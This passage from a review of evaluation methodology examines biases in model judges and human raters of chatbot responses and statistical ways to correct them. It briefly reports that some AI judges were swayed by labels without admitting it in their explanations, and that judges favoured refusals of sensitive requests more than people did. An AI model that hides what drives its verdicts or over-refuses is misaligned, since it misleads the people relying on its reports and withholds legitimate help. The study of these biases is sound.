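As in swap tests with people, changed choices don't necessarily mean position bias. GPT-OSS-120b changed its choice in 24% of pairs when the summaries came first, but favoured the second position by only half a point overall. Its choices may have been unstable, or it may have favoured the first position in some pairs and the second in others.

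Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, separated instability from bias by sending each original prompt twice. Their measure is

Excess = share of choices that change after a swap − share that change on an exact repeat

Seven ordinary model judges compared 439 pairs of responses to questions ranging from coding to role play. The excess, which measures position bias, was 37 points for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 21 for GPT-4o, both from 2024, but at most 6 for five models from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. Position bias has apparently become much weaker in recent models, though the responses in these pairs may also have been easier to tell apart than the *Guardian* summaries.

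The improvement doesn't extend to every kind of judge. Lukassen and colleagues also tested eight typed decision models, cheaper systems that return a probability for each allowed answer without writing text. All eight had a position bias, with an excess of up to 24 points. A claim that most people preferred one response also easily swayed some of them. On that test, Qwen3.8-27B, an ordinary language model, had an excess of 6 points, while two decision models built from it had 26 and 27.

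The high rate of unchanged verdicts in *PARIKSHA* doesn't show that people are less prone to position bias than model judges. The *Guardian* study used single judges instead of majority votes, allowed no ties, compared very similar summaries, and had no people rate the same pairs.

### Length, tone and labels

Before the *Guardian* researchers equalised the summaries' lengths, the longer summary won 74% of the comparisons that had a winner. Afterwards, it won 57%, and the winning summary was only about one word longer on average. Shortening and rewriting the summaries may also have changed their content, but length, or something associated with it, evidently mattered a lot.

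Newer AI judges don't all favour longer answers. Lukassen and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo pad one of two answers to mathematics and science questions. GPT-3.5 Turbo rewarded the padding, whereas the 2026 models penalised it. Penalising padding looks like an improvement when the worse answer is padded, but it is a bias if it makes the judge reject a better answer for being long-winded. All five 2026 models showed this bias when the better answer was padded.

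Emotional wording had a stronger effect. When the researchers rewrote the better answer in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone, a typical decision model's accuracy fell from 99% to 42%, and the 2026 model judges were also biased. But the rewriting could have made the answers less clear, and clarity was one of the qualities that made an answer better. Ratings from people would help show how much of the fall is due to mistakes by the models.

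Soumik's *Judging the Judges* likewise found that style mattered more than position. Across five somewhat older judges, the style bias ranged from 0.10 to 0.76, mostly in favour of formatted text over plain prose, while position bias was at most 0.04. Llama and two Gemini models preferred expanded answers, GPT-4o was almost neutral about length, and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred concise answers.

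Labels unrelated to the text can also influence an AI judge. *The Silent Judge* labelled responses as written by a human, an expert or a language model, or as dating from 1950 or 2025. The labels affected the choices of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but the models didn't acknowledge them in their explanations. A developer therefore can't rule out a bias by reading a judge's explanations.

The effect may be small in current models. *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026) had Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon mark the same human-written documents under different filenames, 152 times for each combination. Documents with "Chen" in the filename scored about 0.05 lower than those with "Sergey", and the evidence for that gap was borderline.

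### People and models on the same items

A fair comparison needs people and models to judge the same items in the same way. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) compared them this way on 60 pairs of stories. In each pair, one story came from a reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering. People preferred that story 55.2% of the time, while the model judge preferred it in 59 of the 60 pairs (98.3%).

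Each of the judge's five configurations alone favoured the reasoning model in 87% to 99% of decisive comparisons on average, whereas people's individual votes for separate qualities favoured it 58% of the time. Combining the five configurations' verdicts therefore doesn't explain the gap, although combining verdicts does make a preference look more uniform.

The gap also doesn't prove that the people were right. Careless answers and real differences in taste would both bring their share closer to 50%. But the judge's answers didn't show that readers' preferences varied so much. Its answers had also agreed strongly with human ratings in an earlier study, so a judge that agrees with people on one set of texts may not agree with them on texts by newer models.

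*Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* compared three models' choices with people's on more than 27,000 pairs of responses. The models preferred refusals of sensitive requests more often than people did. They also favoured detail and formality in academic advice, and disfavoured legal advice to take active steps such as calling the police or filing a lawsuit. A developer who replaced human raters with these models would reward somewhat different chatbot behaviour.

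Agreement also needs to be measured the same way for the judge and for people. If only the judge is compared with pooled human ratings, as in *Beyond Third-Person Audits*, it can look better than it is. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) corrected this mismatch in three benchmarks, which included code summaries and descriptions of code changes, and found that people did better overall in all three.

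### When people and model judges share a bias

Developers usually validate a model judge by measuring how often it agrees with people. If those people are biased, a judge that shares their bias will score higher.

Suppose a developer has 100 pairs of responses, and the longer response is better in 50 of them. People choose correctly in all 50 of those pairs, but in only 30 of the 50 where the shorter response is better, so they are right in 80 pairs overall. One judge always picks the better response. A second judge favours length, as people do, and picks the shorter response in only 25 pairs, all of them among the 30 where people picked it.

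| Judge | Correct choices | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Always picks the better response | 100 | 80 |
| Favours length, as people do | 75 | 95 |

The developer would choose the second judge, even though it is right less often than the first judge or the people. Collecting more human ratings would only make the wrong result more certain.

A search for biases can go wrong in the same way. *Auditing the Judge*, a 2026 preprint by researchers at Microsoft and Yonsei University, looks for features that explain why a judge and people disagree. It then takes cases where they agree, changes one feature of a response, and measures how far the judge's decision shifts. This can uncover biases nobody had thought to list. But in the example above, the perfect judge chose the shorter response in all 20 of its disagreements with people, so the method could wrongly report a bias towards brevity.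 Only 5 of the second judge's 25 errors would appear as disagreements.

*Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) points out that a difference between human and model ratings may reflect a bias in the model, a bias in the people, or neither. Human preferences, including a taste for length, are the right standard for predicting which response users will choose, but a poorer one for finding the more accurate or useful response.

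The problem is worse when the people saw the model's answers first. Schroeder and colleagues scored GPT-4's labels with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that accounts for both wrong and missed labels. The same GPT-4 labels scored 0.47 when labels from workers without suggestions counted as correct, and 0.79 when the correct labels came from workers who had seen GPT-4's. Llama 3.1's score rose from 0.44 to 0.79 in the same way.

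Some of that rise could be legitimate if the suggestions helped workers notice labels they would otherwise have missed. Comparing each model's labels with those of workers who saw the other model's suggestions would help check this. If both groups of workers had moved towards better labels, GPT-4 should score well against both, but if they had mainly copied the suggestions, it should score well only against the group that saw its own.

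Sometimes there is no single human standard for a model judge to match. In *Jury Duty*, Joty (2026) collected American and Chinese ratings of 626 image-prompt pairs on food, fashion and architecture. Each group was internally consistent, with reliabilities of 0.86 and 0.74 (1 is perfect agreement), but on one evaluation question the correlation between the groups was −0.12. The correlation is low partly because Joty selected contested items to split the groups. On items like these, a model judge that matches one group will disagree with the other, and an average of the two may not represent either group.

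## Ways to reduce the biases, and the evidence for each

A developer can reduce these biases by redesigning the task or by correcting the ratings afterwards. Redesign is usually better, because it can prevent a bias that nobody could detect in the finished ratings. However, researchers have tested few design changes on ratings of chatbot responses.

| Change to the task | Bias it targets | Main cost | Evidence |
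|---|---|---|---|
| Separate random order for each worker | Order effects | Slightly more complex software | Recommendation only |
| Each pair in both orders | Position bias | None, if half the workers see each order | Follows from arithmetic |
| One quality per task | Halo effect | More reading time and pay | Experiments with mixed results |
| Practice items and a described scale | Unsettled use of the scale | A few minutes per worker | One test on translators, alongside other changes |
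| No reference score, or several different ones | Anchoring | Loss of a common unit | One small experiment on removal |
| Same workers and period for all chatbots | Leniency, time of day | New ratings of older chatbots | Simulations, for the same workers only |
| Equal limits on items per worker | Too much influence for a few workers | Slower collection | Simulations |

### Order and placement

If all workers see the responses in the same order, each response shifts all their ratings of the next one in the same direction, and adding workers doesn't reduce the error. Mathur and colleagues recommend giving each worker a separate random order, which turns this shared bias into noise. Suppose a rating goes up by 2 points after a good response and down by 2 after a bad one. With a shared order, a response that follows a good one averages 2 points too high. With separate orders and 16 workers,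 the typical error is 2/√16, or half a point.

This remedy is easy to apply and the reasoning behind it is sound, but Mathur and colleagues did not test it. It also prevents a form of cheating they describe, in which someone raises a system's score by always placing its output after a good one. But it does not make any single rating more accurate, so it does little to improve training data with only one rating per response.

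Randomising the sides in a pairwise comparison works the same way. *DARC* (2026), which presents a method for choosing responses when people's preferences differ, describes a typical current procedure. The researchers randomised left and right separately for each worker and comparison, shuffled the items for each worker, and hid the systems' names. Hiding the names also keeps a chatbot's reputation from influencing the ratings.

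Random placement can still put one response first more often than the other. If response A comes first in 60 of 100 comparisons and the position effect is 4 points, A's share of wins will be 0.8 points too high. Showing each pair in both orders equally often removes that error. Different workers can see the two orders, so nobody has to judge the same pair twice.

### The same workers for every chatbot

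Leniency does the most harm when different workers rate different chatbots. In *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) tested ways of dividing the work, using nearly 140,000 ratings that 13 professional translators gave to translated passages. They drew many smaller, simulated studies from these ratings and checked how often, when one study found a significant difference between systems, a second study ranked those systems the same way.

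Based on this evidence, they strongly recommend that the same person rate every system's output for a given input. Each rater's leniency then affects all the systems equally, as do tastes that apply only to some inputs, such as strictness about style in news articles. A developer comparing two chatbots could do this by having each worker rate both chatbots' responses to the same prompts, even on separate screens.

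Riley and colleagues also recommend collecting only one rating per item when the budget is fixed, so that more items can be rated. They warn that this may not hold for other kinds of evaluation. Crowd workers' ratings are probably noisier than those of professional translators, and a developer who needs an accurate score for each response can't rely on one rating. Riley and colleagues also judge a rating method by whether its rankings are repeatable, not whether they are correct, so a method that always favoured long translations could score very well.

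The evidence for rating all the chatbots in the same period comes from the shifts at Bing and in the BlenderBot study; the simulations did not cover when ratings were collected. Rating them together costs more, because the developer has to pay for new ratings of an older chatbot each time. A cheaper option is to mix a sample of old responses into the new batch. Those responses have not changed, so if their average rating was 68 last month and is 64 now, the difference must come from the workers, the conditions or chance.

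Equal limits on items per worker stop a few fast workers from dominating the results. Riley and colleagues recommend equal shares, and note that many platforms, including Mechanical Turk, set no limit by default. Equal limits make the study slower, since fast workers have to stop early. Tight limits also make each worker's leniency harder to estimate, because there are fewer ratings to average. If a worker's ratings have noise of 15 points, the average of six ratings is typically off by about 6 points.

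Showing several responses on one screen can save money. In *Contrastive ESA* (2026), Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues had professional translators score Japanese translations from 0 to 100, with one to four versions on the screen. Showing three at once cut the time per passage from 77.8 to 53.7 seconds and the average gap between two translators' scores for the same translation from 20.0 to 17.0 points.

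Position on the screen made little difference, but a translation scored about 0.5 points lower on average when a stronger one appeared beside it. The researchers consider this negligible and choose the translations on each screen at random. Random selection doesn't remove the effect entirely, because the best system never appears beside a better one. The gaps between systems may therefore look slightly too large, though their ranking should not change.

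### Practice items and described scales

Order effects tend to fade as workers get used to a task, so a developer could start each worker with practice items and discard those ratings. At Bing, workers' tendency to match their first label disappeared after about ten labels, so about ten practice items may be enough. Adding ten to a batch of 50 would raise the cost by about a fifth. The practice items should range from poor to excellent, because starting with a run of good items can make workers stricter later.

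Zouhar and colleagues tested something similar in a smaller experiment. They gave translators an interactive tutorial, a scale with steps of 5 points, and a fuller description of each part of the scale. For example, a score of 45 to 60 meant that a translation was usable only after substantial revision. The average gap between two translators' scores fell from 15.9 to 13.4 points, a drop unlikely to be due to chance. The time per passage rose from 151 to 167 seconds.

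The gap between a translator's own repeated scores fell only slightly, from 5.9 to 5.5 points. This fits the idea that the changes mainly helped different people use the scale the same way. But the researchers introduced all the changes together, so the benefit may have come from the descriptions rather than the practice.

### The price of separate questions

The usual remedy for halo effects is to have workers rate each quality in a separate task. In *RankME*, this raised agreement between workers in most comparisons. It also costs more, because workers read the same text several times. Ito and Kashima paid twice as much for separate ratings of a text as for joint ones.

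When workers rated restaurant reviews on all five qualities at once instead of in separate tasks, the variance of a worker's ratings across the qualities fell from 0.54 to 0.34. For personal profiles, it fell from 0.56 to 0.40. A halo effect could explain the drop, but the researchers ran the separate tasks on different days, so some of the extra variance in the separate ratings may be noise from changes in workers' mood or standards.

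A developer who needs only a measure of overall quality can avoid both the halo and the extra cost by asking only about that.

### A checklist for a chatbot task

*A Checklist to Combat Cognitive Biases in Crowdsourcing* (Draws, Rieger and colleagues, 2021) adapts twelve questions that Kahneman, Lovallo and Sibony wrote for business decisions. The task's developer goes through the list before collecting data, then measures, reduces or at least documents each bias that seems possible.

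Suppose a developer asks workers to rate 60 responses from an old and a new chatbot. Each screen has questions about helpfulness, fluency and accuracy. It also shows a human reply with a score of 100 and the average score from earlier workers. The introduction calls the new chatbot "improved". The table applies the checklist to this example.

| Item on the checklist | Possible problem | Possible change |
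|---|---|---|
| Self-interest bias | Payment per response rewards rushing | Pay for a realistic time and include attention checks |
| Affect heuristic | Workers who like a cheerful tone rate it as more helpful | Ask separately how much they like the tone |
| Groupthink | Workers copy the average score on the screen | Hide it |
| Salience bias | Bold headings attract attention | Show some responses as plain text and compare the ratings |
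| Confirmation bias | Workers look for signs that the new chatbot is better | Hide the names and the word "improved" |
| Availability bias | A question about nurses evokes stereotypes | Compare ratings of responses that differ only in the person's gender |
| Anchoring effect | Ratings move towards 100 or towards the first rating | Leave out the reference for some workers, and shuffle the items |
| Halo effect | Fluent responses get high marks for accuracy | Ask about accuracy in a separate task |
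| Sunk cost fallacy | Workers discover the length late and finish carelessly | State the length in advance and use shorter batches |
| Overconfidence | Workers judge medical facts they don't know | Recruit qualified people or offer a "can't tell" option |
| Disaster neglect | Workers don't know that failed checks could hurt their record | Explain the consequences before they accept |
| Loss aversion | Vague rules about rejected work drive careful workers away | Promise payment for honest work |

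The checklist makes problems easier to notice, but it doesn't cover all of them. For example, if the developer had collected the old chatbot's ratings a month earlier, none of the twelve items would have covered that.

Draws and colleagues tried the checklist on a task in which workers judged the viewpoint of search results on debated topics. In a pilot with 109 workers, the correlation between a worker's first rating and the average of their later ones was 0.31, which the researchers took as a sign of anchoring. They then kept only search results with a clear viewpoint and recruited workers with better records. In the new data, from 56 workers, the correlation was 0.04, and agreement between workers, measured by a statistic similar to kappa, rose from 0.21 to 0.79.

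This is weak evidence that the changes reduced anchoring. Leniency could have produced the original correlation, and the fall from 0.31 to 0.04 is only about 1.7 standard errors. The rise in agreement is much larger, but removing ambiguous items would raise agreement even if the workers judged no better. A chatbot developer who removed such items would lose the close cases that often matter most.

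Draws and colleagues also applied the checklist to 27 crowdsourcing papers from 2018 to 2020. They judged anchoring possible in 81% and a halo effect in 78%, but only eight papers discussed any cognitive bias as a possible influence.

### Warnings, instructions and reporting

Changing the instructions that workers receive is a very inexpensive way to try to reduce bias. *Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models* (2024) describes two instructions that researchers have tried on crowd workers. One asks workers to give the answer they think most other workers would choose, and the other warns them about their own possible biases. According to Ito and Kashima, a 2019 study by Hube and colleagues found that such instructions can reduce biases that come from strong opinions.

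That result concerned debated topics, where a worker's views may differ from other people's. But if every worker sees the same anchor, such as a reference score that raises all their ratings, a worker who correctly predicts the majority's answer will also give a rating that is too high.

A direct test would need four groups of workers, who see only a reference, only a warning, both, or neither. A useful warning would shrink the reference's effect on ratings. If the warning lowered ratings equally with and without the reference, it would only have made workers stricter.

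*In Crowd Veritas* (2025) studies how crowd workers judge the truth of statements. It recommends checklists, well-tested instructions and a chance for workers to revise their first labels, and warns that unnecessary questionnaires can distract them. The chance to revise may not be enough to overcome anchoring, since workers in Eickhoff's two-step task could change their answers but often kept the wrong ones.

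Recent guidance puts more emphasis on reporting. Mei and colleagues list 20 details that papers should generally report about human evaluations, such as how the researchers recruited raters and how well the raters agreed. More than half of the 284 papers they reviewed reported seven or fewer. Only 22% described any procedure for ensuring rating quality, and no researchers calculated in advance how many ratings they needed. Mei and colleagues recommend reporting the core details, explaining the choice of design, and demanding more rigour when researchers use human ratings to check model judges. Better reporting lets readers see which precautions researchers took, but it does not itself reduce bias.

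### Standardising each worker's scores

After collecting the ratings, a developer can correct for leniency. The invented example below has three workers, two chatbots and no noise. Chatbot A deserves a rating of 60 and chatbot B deserves 65.

| Worker | Leniency | Ratings of A | Ratings of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generous | +20 | 80, 80, 80 | 85 |
| Average | 0 | 60, 60 | 65, 65 |
| Strict | −20 | 40 | 45, 45, 45 |

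All three workers prefer B by 5 points, but the raw averages are 66.7 for A and 58.3 for B. A's average is higher because the generous worker rated A more often.

The simplest correction subtracts each worker's average from that worker's ratings. The averages are 81.25, 62.5 and 43.75, and after the subtraction B leads by 4.2 points. The lead falls short of 5 because the strict worker rated B, the better chatbot, more often. B's quality raised that worker's average, so subtracting the average removes some of B's lead.

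Researchers often also divide by the spread of the worker's ratings, which gives a standard score, or z-score:

z = (rating − worker's average) / standard deviation of the worker's ratings

Converting each worker's ratings to z-scores helps when one worker uses the whole scale and another stays between 40 and 60. *ELQA* (2022), which evaluated answers to questions about English, did this with ratings from 1 to 5. The paper notes that the calculation ignores which answers belong to the same question. If a worker's questions happened to have better answers, the calculation would therefore remove some of the real difference in quality from that worker's ratings.

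Standardising each worker's ratings erases any difference between two chatbots if each worker rates only one of them, because every worker's average becomes zero. The spread of a worker's ratings is also unreliable when there are only a few, and if they are all the same, the formula divides by zero.

Riley and colleagues recommend z-scores only weakly, because the largest gains from them came in studies where the group's other advice was not followed. If all workers rate both chatbots equally often, each worker's leniency already cancels out of the difference between the chatbots' average ratings.

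### Estimating quality and leniency together

Kulikov and Miller (2018), in *Importance of Search and Evaluation Strategies in Neural Dialogue Modeling*, proposed a Bayesian correction, which combines the ratings with assumptions about how much quality and leniency are likely to vary. Crowd workers talked to a chatbot and scored the conversation from 1 to 4. The basic equation is

Observed score = quality of the chatbot + leniency of the worker + noise

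In symbols, S(i, j) is worker *j*'s score for chatbot *i*, M(i) is the chatbot's quality and B(j) is the worker's leniency. The symbol ~ means "follows the distribution":

μ(i) ~ Uniform(1, 4)

M(i) ~ Normal(μ(i), 1)

B(j) ~ Normal(0, 1)

S(i, j) ~ Normal(M(i) + B(j), 1)

Before any data are added, the model gives equal probability to every level of average quality from 1 to 4 and sets workers' expected leniency to zero. Fitting the model to the scores then gives plausible values for quality and leniency.

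The example with three workers shows what this does. Suppose that leniency and noise vary equally, as in Kulikov and Miller's model, and that every level of quality is equally likely. The estimate of a worker's leniency is then

Leniency = sum of (rating − estimated quality of the chatbot) / (number of ratings + 1)

The extra 1 pulls the estimate towards zero, because a few high ratings could be due to noise. Solving for everything at once gives a leniency of +15.4 for the generous worker, 0 for the average one and −15.4 for the strict one. The corrected scores are

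A = [3 × (80 − 15.4) + 2 × 60 + (40 + 15.4)] / 6 = 61.5

B = [(85 − 15.4) + 2 × 65 + 3 × (45 + 15.4)] / 6 = 63.5

The ranking reverses, and B now leads by about 2 points. The correction is conservative because each worker gave only four ratings. With ten times as many ratings in the same proportions, B would lead by 4.6 points.

Kulikov and Miller applied the correction to about 200 conversations with 41 workers. Each worker could have at most six conversations with each version of the chatbot. The versions differed only in how they searched for a reply. Greedy search picks the most likely next word, beam search tracks several possible replies at once, and iterative beam search repeats beam search to find more varied replies. Some workers talked to another person instead of a chatbot.

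| Partner | Raw average | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy search | 2.56 | 2.30 |
| Beam search | 2.67 | 2.70 |
| Iterative beam search | 2.80 | 2.67 |
| Human | 3.62 | 3.37 |

Beam search and iterative beam search swapped places in the ranking after the correction, but their corrected scores differ by only 0.03 and each has an uncertainty of about 0.25, so the data can't show which is better. Greedy search's gap behind beam search grew from 0.11 points to 0.40. Since nobody knows the true scores, the study can't show that the corrected ones are more accurate. A developer could test this by splitting the workers into two random groups and checking whether the groups' corrected scores agree better than their raw averages do.

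In *Multi-Turn Beam Search for Neural Dialogue Modeling*, Kulikov, Lee and Cho (2019) reused the method on 1,516 conversations between 332 workers and 29 versions of a chatbot. Workers had fewer than five conversations each on average, so a typical worker rated only a few of the versions. Raw averages are least trustworthy when each worker rates so few versions, but the estimates of workers' leniency are also rough.

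Developers can add terms for other recorded features. When workers marked single exchanges as good or bad, Kulikov and Miller included a term for each exchange's position in the conversation. A similar term could adjust for the side of the screen or the hour of the day, as long as each chatbot appeared in all the conditions.

Two recent papers use a related method, the many-facet Rasch model, which comes from educational testing. It is designed for Likert scales and doesn't assume that the steps are equally far apart. *Rating the Raters* (2026) applies it to ratings of hateful comments. In the usual notation, with θ for the comment's position on the scale, the model is

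Log-odds of choosing step *k* over step *k* − 1 = θ − question difficulty − rater severity − threshold for step *k*

In *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026) use this kind of model to correct human ratings of AI-written summaries for severity, the opposite of leniency. They also discuss centrality, the habit of avoiding the ends of the scale, which a severity term alone doesn't remove.

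Ito and Kashima also tried to correct for the halo effect. Their model assumes that each worker forms a general impression of each text, which influences all five of the worker's ratings. They used joint ratings from five to ten workers to estimate the averages of about 100 separate ratings. For the general quality of the reviews, the version with all their changes raised the correlation with those averages from 0.34 to 0.42 with five workers and from 0.31 to 0.60 with ten. For the profiles, it raised the correlation from 0.67 to 0.71 with five workers but lowered it from 0.73 to 0.67 with six.

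These results are unstable. The basic model's correlation for the reviews fell from 0.64 with seven workers to 0.31 with ten, although more ratings should improve it. The comparison also left out the plain average of the joint ratings, so it is unclear whether the extra complexity would benefit a developer.

### What correction cannot restore

All the leniency corrections rely on differences between workers. An anchor that affects every worker equally creates no such differences, so the model's estimates of chatbot quality include the anchor's effect. How much this matters depends on how the anchor changes the ratings.

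| Situation | Chatbot A | Chatbot B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deserved scores | 60 | 80 | 20 |
| Anchor adds 10 points to every score | 70 | 90 | 20 |
| Anchor pulls every score 30% of the way to 100 | 72 | 86 | 14 |

An anchor that adds the same amount to every score leaves the difference between the chatbots intact, but a pull towards 100 shrinks it. In general, a pull of a fraction *p* leaves

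Observed difference = (1 − *p*) × deserved difference

Subtracting a worker's leniency can't undo this, because it changes both chatbots' scores by the same amount and leaves the gap at 14. Dividing the gap by 0.7 would restore it to 20, but researchers can't work out the 0.7 from the ratings, because chatbots that deserve 72 and 86 would get the same ratings without any anchor. Researchers could tell the two cases apart only with an experiment that removes or varies the reference.

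Z-scores help only when the bias pulls some workers' ratings more strongly than others'. Dividing by the spread of each worker's ratings then makes ratings more comparable across workers, but it doesn't recover how many points apart the responses deserved to be.

A bias that pulls some ratings more than others can reverse the ranking. Suppose one response deserves 60 but is hard to judge, so workers move it 60% of the way to 100 and give it 84. Another deserves 75 and is easy to judge, so they move it only 10% of the way and give it 77.5. Every worker then rates the worse response higher, and estimating workers' leniency would not reveal the problem.

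### Whether to keep the reference

Removing the reference removes the anchor, but it also leaves workers without a common scale. If one worker rates out of 10 and another out of 100, an average of their raw ratings would be meaningless. This may be why some workers without a reference gave low ratings in the 2020 experiment by Santhanam and colleagues.

A difference in units is easier to correct than a pull towards 100, because on a logarithmic scale it is a form of leniency, which the developer can estimate and subtract. Leaving out the reference is therefore probably safer for comparing chatbots, as long as the same workers rate all the chatbots and each worker gives enough ratings.

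Removing the reference reply is a bigger loss for a developer who needs scores with a fixed meaning, for example to decide whether a chatbot is ready for release. A scale with described steps, like the one in *Contrastive ESA*, gives workers a common standard without setting one particular reply at 100. Workers may still anchor on the descriptions, but these are spread over the whole scale.

If the developer keeps a reference, they can easily show different groups of workers different values for it, such as 50, 100 and 200. After dividing each rating by the value shown, the developer can use any remaining differences between the groups to roughly estimate how strongly the reference value anchors the ratings. This estimate can't be made from ratings that all used the same reference value.
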